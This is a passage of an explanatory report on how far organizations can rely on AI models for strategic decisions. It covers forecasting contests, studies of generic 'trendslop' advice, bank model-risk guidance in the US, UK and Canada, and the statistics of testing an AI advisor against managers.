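But Gemini was known to be the best model only after the contest. A company has to choose its advisor beforehand, and could easily have chosen another. Anthropic's two models in the contest, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were among the leading models of the time on most standard tests, yet finished near the bottom of the AI ranking. Of three well-known tests the researchers checked, only Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, clearly correlated with success in the contest, and it accounted for about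 a third of the differences between models.

The researchers repeated the contest with 26 new projects. GPT-5, set to think for longer, scored about 0.69 and Gemini 0.63. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version, fell from 0.71 in the first contest to 0.49. Part of the general decline came from harder questions, since 15% of the pairs ended within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the first contest. Models that had done well the first time tended to do well again, but the correlation was far from perfect. A company that averaged the predictions of a few good models might have been slightly less accurate than the eventual winner, but avoided relying on a single model that had a bad round.

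No people took part in the second contest, so the measured gap between humans and AI comes only from the first 30 projects. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the gap on this kind of task has likely grown.

The trap also applies when the person checking the AI has only the information the AI had. The investors had read the same summaries as Gemini and knew nothing else about the projects, so they could add only their own reading of those summaries. A manager who has met the founders and knows that their engineer has just quit has more to add, much like someone who knows about the professor's broken leg. The contest excluded private information by design, so it cannot show how much that information is worth.

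### How far a crowdfunding contest resembles strategy

Csaszar and colleagues apply their results mainly to early screening, such as a venture fund sorting through pitches or a company listing possible acquisitions. They acknowledge that the contest was simpler than most strategic decisions. Every project came in the same tidy format, the results arrived within weeks, and no rival changed its plans in response to a forecast. The forecasters also didn't have to make the projects succeed. A company that will buy another firm and then run it has to predict how customers will react and whether its own staff can merge two payroll systems.

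The study also simplified the human side of the comparison. Its managers spent fifteen minutes on unfamiliar products for $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus, so they were probably worse judges than people who have sold similar products for twenty years. They had no stake in the answer, whereas managers deciding for their own company often do. The cases of Zillow and Krafton suggest that having a stake can make a manager's judgment worse than a stranger's.

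The test left out the money already pledged, which made it fair but unrealistic. A potential investor would have looked at that figure first, and it was probably the best clue available. An organization that asks an AI about a shortlist should therefore check whether the AI has the facts its own people would look up before answering.

### Matching the best human forecasters

Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, are much harder to beat than managers recruited online. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about things like share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast outcomes, and are often about one-off events.

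In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that the test could not detect a difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

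Cassi's system is also more elaborate than an ordinary chatbot. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning. A director who types a question into a chatbot cannot assume the same accuracy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the facts are not in dispute. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had been resolved two years later. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate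 how the two groups would have compared on the same ones, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

The comparison may also understate how well the AI systems forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement, *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any particular member. An AI that equals the median may therefore be better than most individual superforecasters. This matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models and so are a kind of crowd themselves.

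A more serious objection concerns what the forecasters could see. Each market question came with the current probability from the website it was taken from, known as the market price. Good Judgment noted that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and asked whether today's leaders also mostly copy them. Dominus worked out what copying would earn on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50:

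| Forecaster, market questions | Score (August 2026) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

442 of the 527 entries did clearly worse than the price they had been shown. None did clearly better once Dominus adjusted for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

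The claim of parity still largely holds. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. The institute had already disclosed the arrangement, and Dominus objects to how other people use its results. Dominus also checked whether the market had been unusually easy to beat on the superforecasters' questions, but correcting for this changed almost nothing.

For a company, though, relying on market prices is a bigger problem, because there is no betting market on whether a furniture maker's first foreign factory will be profitable. Without market prices, the baseline models, which lack the leading systems' research tools, did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. A more capable system would probably do better, but the table does not show by how much, because its scores combine the system's own judgment with what it took from the market. Good Judgment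 describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions by relying heavily on market data. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they were more confident that a rate cut was coming.

Other contests don't settle whether people or AI systems forecast better. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists four quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus in which professional forecasters beat the AI entries, the last in the second quarter of 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded in July that the best people and the best systems were too close to tell apart, but there was less evidence about long-term or very unusual events.

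The institute planned to replace the old human baseline with a new round of superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Few organizations will need to wait for those results. Hardly any company employs superforecasters, so a system that forecasts nearly as well as they do probably beats most boards on questions with a clear answer by a set date.

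### Seven models with similar advice

Forecasting is only part of strategy, and AI models look much less impressive in a study of the advice they give. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two opposing strategies. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the number of simulations at 15,000. The choices covered seven tensions that managers often face:

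- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
- centralizing or decentralizing
- focusing on the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- making radical or incremental changes
- differentiating a product or selling a standard one cheaply
- automating work or using AI to assist the people who do it

The researchers varied the company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the wording of the request. Some prompts asked an open question and others asked for pros and cons. On most of the tensions, the models kept choosing the same side, nearly always favoring differentiation, assisting workers and the long term. According to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, the models differed noticeably from one another only on exploration versus exploitation. When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both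 options, such as a distinctive product and the lowest costs.

Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop" and attribute it to training data, in which words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" sound more positive than "commoditization". Better prompts and more background had little effect. The Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a newsletter, reports that detailed information about the organization shifted the recommendations by only about 11%, but it does not explain how the researchers measured the shift.

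The researchers expected models that responded to each company's situation to give varied answers, so they took the uniformity as a sign that the models were not doing so. That inference holds only where the situation should have changed the answer. A doctor can consider each patient's circumstances and still tell every smoker to quit. Suppose that differentiation is the better choice for 80 companies out of 100. An advisor that recommends it to all of them is right 80 times. A second advisor studies each company and identifies 15 of the 20 exceptions, but also wrongly tells 20 of the other 80 to compete on price. Its advice looks better tailored, but it is right only 75 times.

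The companies in the study were simulated, so there are no later results to show which advisor the models resemble. Some of the fixed preferences may be reasonable defaults. For instance, a start-up and a conglomerate may not need different advice about whether to automate work or assist the people doing it.

Other preferences are harder to defend. A company with six weeks of cash has to deal with the short term first, and a maker of standard screws whose customers compare only prices may gain little from a distinctive brand. A model that still recommends focusing on the long term in the first case, or differentiation in the second, has failed to use the most important fact about the company. Even a default that is usually right is of little use as advice, because the company could have written it down without asking the model. Like the forecaster who gives every project a 30% chance, an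 advisor that repeats a default cannot help with the exceptions.

A company can check this on its own question by changing one important fact in the briefing, such as cutting three years of cash to six weeks, and asking again in a new conversation. The recommendation should change in response, but not when the company alters something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, draw a related distinction between a model's ability to reach correct conclusions and the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant details change. A model can fail in either way, and the trendslop study mostly concerns a third problem, recommendations that change too little when relevant details change.

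The two studies' results may differ because the tasks did. In the Kickstarter contest, the models predicted which of two specific products would raise more money. They did well, which they couldn't have done without using the details. In the trendslop study, they chose between broad labels, some of which sound much better than others. This suggests that the furniture maker would get more useful advice by asking whether a €900 oak table or a €200 pine one will earn more in its first year than by asking whether to differentiate. No one seems to have tested this directly.

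### From judging options to doing the work

In both studies, people had already decided what the options were. Much of the work behind a strategic decision comes earlier, in finding facts, noticing which ones matter and thinking of options that nobody has proposed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on this kind of work by giving them its staff's tasks. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the group's requirements on average.

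In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An organization that chose its advisor by benchmark scores would have missed that gap.

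The kinds of mistakes an AI makes matter more here than its average performance. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A board that receives a paper with these faults may choose well among the options in front of it and never learn of a better one. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so if the furniture maker has an AI draft one plan and a manager draft another, the company should not ask the same AI which is better.

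Epoch's test covers one organization and uses that organization's own standard for good work. A small company that would otherwise ask an overworked finance manager to research the factory over a weekend might be better off with the AI's 82% score. The scores also come from research and office tasks, and none measures whether a strategic recommendation later proved right.

### Which decisions this evidence covers

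How far an organization should apply these results depends more on the decision than on the model. The table lists features that make a decision similar to or different from the tasks in the Kickstarter contest and ForecastBench, where AI did well.

| Question about the decision | The evidence transfers better if | It transfers poorly if |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI have to do? | Compare defined options or forecast a dated event | Discover what the options are |
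| Where are the important facts? | Almost all of them can go into the briefing | People know them from experience or private conversations |
| What determines the result? | Customers or other outside events | The organization's own execution, or how rivals respond |
| When will the result be clear? | Within months, and everyone will agree on it | After years, or never |
| How familiar is the situation? | Many similar cases exist | It has few precedents |
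| Who would decide otherwise? | Generalists reading the same papers | People with firsthand knowledge or a tested record |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because some problems are easier to fix than others. If the briefing lacks important facts, someone can often write them down, and the comparison may then favor the AI again. If people have overlooked some options, they can look for more before asking the AI to compare them. Slow results are harder to deal with, because they leave the organization without direct evidence of whether the AI or the managers judge better.

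The furniture maker might also have to choose eight of forty outside designs for next year's catalog. The designers all submit similar pitches, customers decide what sells, and the company has sales figures within a season. The evidence for deferring to the AI is strong here, and a director who wants to replace one of its choices should be able to name a fact that was not in the pitches. The decision is also barely strategic, since the company can drop a chair that doesn't sell.

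The foreign factory fails most of the tests when the company treats it as a single question, but parts of it do better. A good AI forecasting system is probably a better judge than the board of whether Polish furniture sales will grow by a tenth by the end of 2028, which is a question about the outside world with a fixed date. The production manager has never run a second site, and whether she can train 200 people in a language she doesn't speak is a question for those who have worked with her. The AI can still help by estimating how often first foreign factories open late, if it can find reliable cases. The company's owners have to decide how much it can afford to lose.

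## Bringing the advisor under model-risk rules

An organization that wants an AI's help with only some questions has to enforce that limit. Someone must write down what the AI is for, notice when colleagues use it for something else, and have enough authority to stop them. Banks already do this for their own models through model-risk management, and their regulators have published detailed guidance on how to do it.

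### The parts of model-risk management

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped this practice since 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2, after the numbers of the Federal Reserve's letters. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments, and advances in modeling.

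The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. Even an accurate model can create this risk. For example, a bank might have a model that accurately predicts which salaried employees will repay their mortgages, but lose money by applying it to freelancers.

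Suppose a bank uses a model to predict mortgage defaults. The model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any gaps in the data. If the developers had data only from years when house prices rose, the inherent risk is high however the bank uses the model. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. The same percentage error costs far more on $20 billion of mortgages than on $20 million of boat loans. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Regulators generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet legal requirements or control its financial risks than in one that picks which customers receive a brochure.

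Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it only has to keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it more material. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. The agencies give no formula for this, so each bank has to set its own thresholds.

Banks also assess aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods. If a bank's mortgage and credit-card models use the same unemployment forecast, an error in the forecast will make both wrong at once. Someone who reviews each model separately can approve both without noticing that they share a forecast.

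Effective challenge is critical review by people who can get a model or its use changed. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say reviewers need enough expertise to find the problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get changes made. A junior analyst in the risk department may have the expertise and independence but still have no effect. The head of mortgage lending has plenty of standing, but may want the model approved because it lets the mortgage department lend more.

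These reviewers need to know which models exist, so banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, with enough information to understand the models' risks individually and together. Documentation lets reviewers track recommendations, responses and exceptions. A good tracking system might have shown JPMorgan's reviewers, before the losses, that nobody had automated the spreadsheet model.

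Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies say the same principles still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product by checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. The bank should also learn what it can about the design and development data, and keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

### Where the US guidance stops

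SR 26-2 is not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities.

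The rules define a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules without any such theory behind it. An AI produces a quantitative estimate when it says a factory has a 70% chance of opening on time, but not when it only recommends building the factory.

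That distinction makes no practical difference for a chatbot, because another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, from the guidance. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. But the same footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. A bank that asks a chatbot whether to buy a competitor is therefore still expected to govern that use, but SR 26-2 does not explain how.

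In a companion bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

### What changed from 2011

The old guidance was longer and stricter. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, regulators had considered it most relevant to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Effective challenge used to depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". The new version mentions incentives only when discussing conflicts of interest. It also puts less weight on separating the people who check models from those who build them, on the grounds that the rigor of a review matters more than the organization chart, and it drops the detailed passages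 on checking computer code and analyzing overrides.

Another law firm, Davis Polk, describes the statement that the guidance is not enforceable as a deliberate departure from the past, when examiners treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Many people in the industry had also found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. Some commentators focus on the missing AI rules. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now sort out many AI problems themselves, particularly with agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in the same publication, argues that banks remain responsible for these risks even if the guidance doesn't cover them. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from the open-source finance industry group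 FINOS, treats the gap as a chance to influence the rules that come next.

The stricter text, SR 11-7, did not stop JPMorgan from switching to its flawed risk model in January 2012. The guidance had been in force for nine months, and the bank had a review group of the kind it described. Still, an organization that borrows from SR 26-2 to govern an AI advisor should restore the analysis of overrides. At Krafton, for instance, a review of the chatbot alone would have missed that the chief executive rejected its sound first answer.

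### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence", a term the OCC took from an executive order, is the government's new name for AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no requirements for banks. It mostly lists things a bank "may" do.

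The OCC (2026) suggests classifying uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency people transfer to the system and the degree of human oversight. It gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

That example could mislead a board, because an AI that only drafts may be writing the paper on which the directors will base a €40 million decision. A company that ranks its AI systems only by how independently they act will put its strategy advisor near the bottom. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors in the framework, including the consequences of the decision, its financial impact and whether the bank can reverse it. On those factors, a recommendation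 to build a factory ranks near the top, even if the AI has no power to sign anything.

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for the framework, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use.

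### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, makes no exception for generative AI in its definition of a model. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect on 17 May 2024. A model must be a quantitative method, but its output can be qualitative, such as a written recommendation. The PRA lists strategic decisions among the business decisions that models inform. According to the Bank of England's page for the statement, the principles apply to all such models "regardless of technology". These expectations apply only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital.

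It is less clear whether the principles are enough for AI. In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss applying them to AI and machine learning, and asked whether the firms' existing arrangements were sufficient (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the same month the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together the heads of model risk at 10 banks and building societies, who reported that early work with AI had exposed gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation. Yet two senior Bank of England officials, Breeden and Woods, wrote in a letter that most firms at a separate series of AI meetings saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they can also believe that the principles are sound and that their own inventories are poor.

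Canada's rules address AI most directly. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, from 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and covers methods that process input data "to generate results". The previous version covered only quantitative estimates, as the Canadian law firm DWW points out.

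Firms asked OSFI whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as summarizing documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for riskier models. In its published replies, OSFI granted no blanket exemption and left firms to rate the risk of each use. Firms also suggested that the rules on deployment should not apply to models that produce a single output and are then no longer used. OSFI refused, warning that such models may be riskier than they look because they lack the controls that surround a model in daily use. Much the same concern applies when a chief executive asks a chatbot one question about an acquisition.

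| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Aimed at | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms that use their own models to calculate required capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| A model's output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Any results |
| Generative AI | Out of scope; the OCC has had a separate framework for examiners since November 2026 | Within the general definition | Covered, along with other AI |

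### Rating a strategy advisor

None of these rules apply to a furniture maker, but the company can borrow from them. Inherent risk will not help it much in deciding where to concentrate its checks, because a large language model is extremely complex and nobody can list its assumptions, whether it is asked to polish an email or recommend a factory. The only part of inherent risk that varies comes from the quality of the briefing, which the company can improve.

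The company therefore has to sort its uses of the AI mainly by materiality, and it should rate each use separately because a chatbot may do hundreds of jobs, whereas a bank's mortgage model does one. The furniture maker might have bought the chatbot to translate product descriptions, which is immaterial. A year later, an analyst might use the same subscription to draft the case for the factory, and no one would review that use because the company hadn't bought a new model. Under SR 26-2, sound practice would be for a bank to review a model again whenever it extends the model's use beyond its original purpose.

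Exposure is harder to measure here than for a loan portfolio. The company knows €40 million is at stake, but exposure also depends on how much the AI's output influences the decision. The AI might have supplied one wage figure or the whole argument. If the company doesn't know which, it should assume the AI supplied the whole argument until it has asked the people involved.

A materiality threshold can also hide aggregate risk. If the company reviews only uses of AI that affect at least €1 million, twelve decisions of €900,000 each would go unreviewed, although together they expose €10.8 million to the same model's mistakes. The company needs to add up what depends on each model, including indirect uses. OSFI expects a review of a vendor's model to include the models that feed into it. Similarly, a company that buys a strategy consultant's report should ask which AI, if any, the consultant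 used.

### A sample inventory entry

The Canadian guideline lists what a firm should record about each model with more than negligible risk, including its owner, version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. The OCC framework adds what a system is not designed to do. Here is what an entry for the furniture maker's factory decision could look like:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
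| Use | Advice on the proposed first foreign factory |
| Model | Name and exact version; bought from an outside supplier; company account only |
| Purpose | Help the directors decide whether to build, and where |
| Materiality | High: €40 million, most of it unrecoverable once construction starts |
| Permitted uses | Forecast outside events with a fixed date, such as Polish furniture sales in 2028. Estimate how often first foreign factories open late, citing cases that staff can check. Compare options that staff have listed. Criticize the draft plan. |
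| Forbidden uses | Judge whether the production manager can run a second site. Set the amount the company can afford to lose. Choose between a plan the AI wrote and one a manager wrote. Write the final recommendation to the board. |
| Owner | Head of strategy, who keeps this entry accurate |
| Challenger | A retired factory director, whom the chair of the audit committee appoints and pays; can postpone the board's vote by up to four weeks |
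| Known limits | Has only the facts in the briefing and what it finds online. May favor fashionable strategies. No record of results on decisions like this one. The supplier discloses little about the training data. |
| Shared dependencies | Finance and legal used the same model to check the plan, so their reviews are not independent of it |
| Records | Every question, briefing and answer, and every override with its reason; the company secretary keeps the copies |
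| Next review | Before the board votes, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or someone wants a new use |

The forbidden uses are the most important part of the advisor's entry. An entry that permits "decision support" is too broad to rule anything out. Samruk-Kazyna's plan for AI to support 70% of its decisions has the same problem. Each forbidden use should be a task that a particular person can do instead.

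An entry like this can quickly become inaccurate. The Bank of England suggests that firms use their inventories to compare a model's intended use with its actual use, and the furniture maker can do this by reading the saved conversations before the vote. If a director asked the AI the night before whether to build, the owner should record it as an exception and tell the board. Conversations on personal accounts won't appear in the company's records. OSFI expects institutions to survey staff to find models missing from the inventory, but people are unlikely to answer honestly if they expect a reprimand.

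It also matters who keeps the records, since Krafton's chief executive was able to delete his own ChatGPT logs.

### A model nobody can inspect

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model may at least learn which facts about borrowers the model uses. The buyer of a leading language model generally cannot examine its training data, and even the supplier cannot fully explain why the model recommended, say, Poland over Vietnam. British and Canadian regulators make little allowance for these limits. The Bank of England expects a firm to satisfy itself that a vendor has validated its model to the firm's own standards. When firms asked Canada's OSFI about vendors that refuse to share enough documentation, it replied that institutions were responsible for obtaining it.

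Even a cooperative supplier of a strategy advisor could not fully meet those standards. The supplier can show that the model does well on general tests, but it has no evidence about whether this furniture maker should build abroad.

SR 26-2 offers a useful precedent for relying on a model before it is fully validated. When a bank urgently needs such a model, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe it as sound practice to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. In banking, this situation is meant to be temporary. An AI that advises on rare, slow decisions may never be fully validated, so the restrictions in its inventory entry should stay in place even after it has given a few good answers.

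An organization that buys advice from outside is still responsible for it. Under guidance that US regulators proposed in September 2026, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The furniture maker's directors will also have to answer to its owners for the factory, whichever company supplied the AI.

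### Challenging an executive who likes the advice

A challenger is most useful in asking whether this use of the advisor is permitted, whether the briefing left out an important fact or option, and whether the directors know the advisor's limits. Those questions are worth asking even if the AI judges the options better than the challenger does. Effective challenge does not mean second-guessing every answer. In the Kickstarter contest, averaging the best model's ranking with an investor's produced a worse ranking than the model's alone. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a person check the AI's decisions.

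Standing is the harder condition to meet. In a bank, the person who wants to use a model is often a department head, and a reviewer who is ignored can appeal to the chief risk officer. With strategic advice, the user may be the chief executive. Maria Park's warning at Krafton was accurate, but naming her as challenger in a model inventory would have changed little, because she had no power to stop her chief executive and no obvious person to appeal to.

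Under the PRA's principles, the board itself should challenge the output of the most material models, and the people who validate models should have the standing and incentives to report problems. The furniture maker's challenger therefore answers to the chair of the audit committee, and the chief executive can neither dismiss him nor set his pay. The challenger can delay the vote by four weeks but not block it, because a veto would hand the decision to someone who has less at stake than the owners and might reject good advice. The delay gives the directors time to read his objection and makes the chief executive answer it.

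This arrangement fails if the directors depend on the chief executive for their seats, or if they prepare for the meeting by asking the same AI what to think of the objection. It also fails in a company whose founder owns most of the shares and chairs the board. The founder can appoint a challenger and write the name in the inventory, but the founder still decides how much standing the challenger has.

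## Testing the advisor and tracking changes to it

A challenger who can postpone a vote still needs evidence of how good the advisor is. Banks get much of their evidence about a model by comparing its output with what happened later, as part of the validation that regulators expect. A board can likewise record its AI advisor's major recommendations and their outcomes, but it will be a long time before the board can learn anything from the record.

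Suppose the furniture maker's managers are right about 70% of the time, and the directors hope that the AI is right 80% of the time. They want a test that an advisor no better than the managers would pass only 5% of the time, and that a true 80% advisor would pass 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of resolved forecasts it takes is approximately:

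n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² = [(0.754 + 0.337) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 119

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each success rate. The pass mark is 92 correct forecasts out of 119. On average, a 70% advisor would get about 83 right and an 80% advisor about 95.

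A board that makes ten strategic decisions a year needs twelve years to collect 119, and must then wait for the last results. The supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. Telling an 80% success rate from 60% takes only 33 forecasts because the gap is bigger, but telling 80% from 75% takes 441. The calculation also assumes that the directors know the managers' success rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from a separate set of decisions, they need about 231 results for the managers and another 231 for the AI.

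### Forecasts that resolve within months

The directors can collect more results most quickly by asking smaller questions. The success of a Polish factory depends partly on events that will be settled soon. In January, the directors could ask the advisor how likely it is that the town grants a building permit by 30 April, that the zloty ends June within 5% of its present rate, or that a certain retailer renews its contract by July. Forty such questions on each of three projects would give 120 results within the year.

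Those 120 results provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because forecasts about the same project tend to go wrong together. The company can correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of forecasts per project and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.2, forty forecasts on each of three projects are equivalent to about 14 independent forecasts, while twelve on each of ten projects are equivalent to about 38. The company should therefore spread its questions across many projects.

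Gambling can also earn a high score when the questions are related. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics who considers the next presidential election a toss-up. If the forecaster assumes that one candidate will win and bases every other forecast on that, they have an even chance of an outstanding score. An honest forecaster, who allows for both results, can hardly ever match that score. Similarly, an advisor that assumed a weak zloty in all forty answers could look brilliant if that one guess proved right.

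A good score would show only that the advisor forecasts near-term events well. The advisor might be right about permits, wages and the exchange rate and still be wrong that a furniture maker should own a foreign factory. It might also forecast well six months ahead but poorly five years ahead.

### Replaying past decisions

A company could instead backtest the advisor by giving it the board paper for a decision the company made in 2019 and comparing its recommendation with what happened. This costs almost nothing and the outcome is already known, but the advisor's training data may include that outcome.

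Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the language model Llama 3.3 only Kodak's name, its stock ticker and the date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A backtest that asked this model for a forecast based on the news of the loan could have measured its memory instead of its judgment.

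The researchers repeated the question for many companies and dates. The model's apparent recall fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when its training data ended. When they asked it to predict share prices from headlines, its predictions worked better for the companies and dates with higher apparent recall, but this advantage disappeared after the cutoff.

Telling a model to ignore events after a given date only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. Some questions had been settled before any model's training data ended, and others were settled after every model's training data ended. The models scored much better on the questions settled earlier, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap.

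Another comparison suggests that the older questions were not simply easier. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data covered the answers had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have seen. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Almost 99% of explanations from models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, yet these models benefited more from hindsight than the others did.

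The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. That is mildly encouraging for a furniture maker, whose own results probably aren't in the training data. But the training data does include the jump in European gas prices in 2022. If the company replays a 2021 decision to buy gas-fired drying kilns, the advisor may warn of a price rise that nobody foresaw at the time.

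Web search adds another leak, even when it is limited to older pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for 393 settled questions with a date limit. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's results were worse. Some websites had updated old pages without changing the date, and others displayed recent headlines beside an old article. On 93 questions with such leaks, an AI model scored 0.24 using only clean pages and about 0.11 using pages with serious leaks. Lower scores are better, and 0.24 is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

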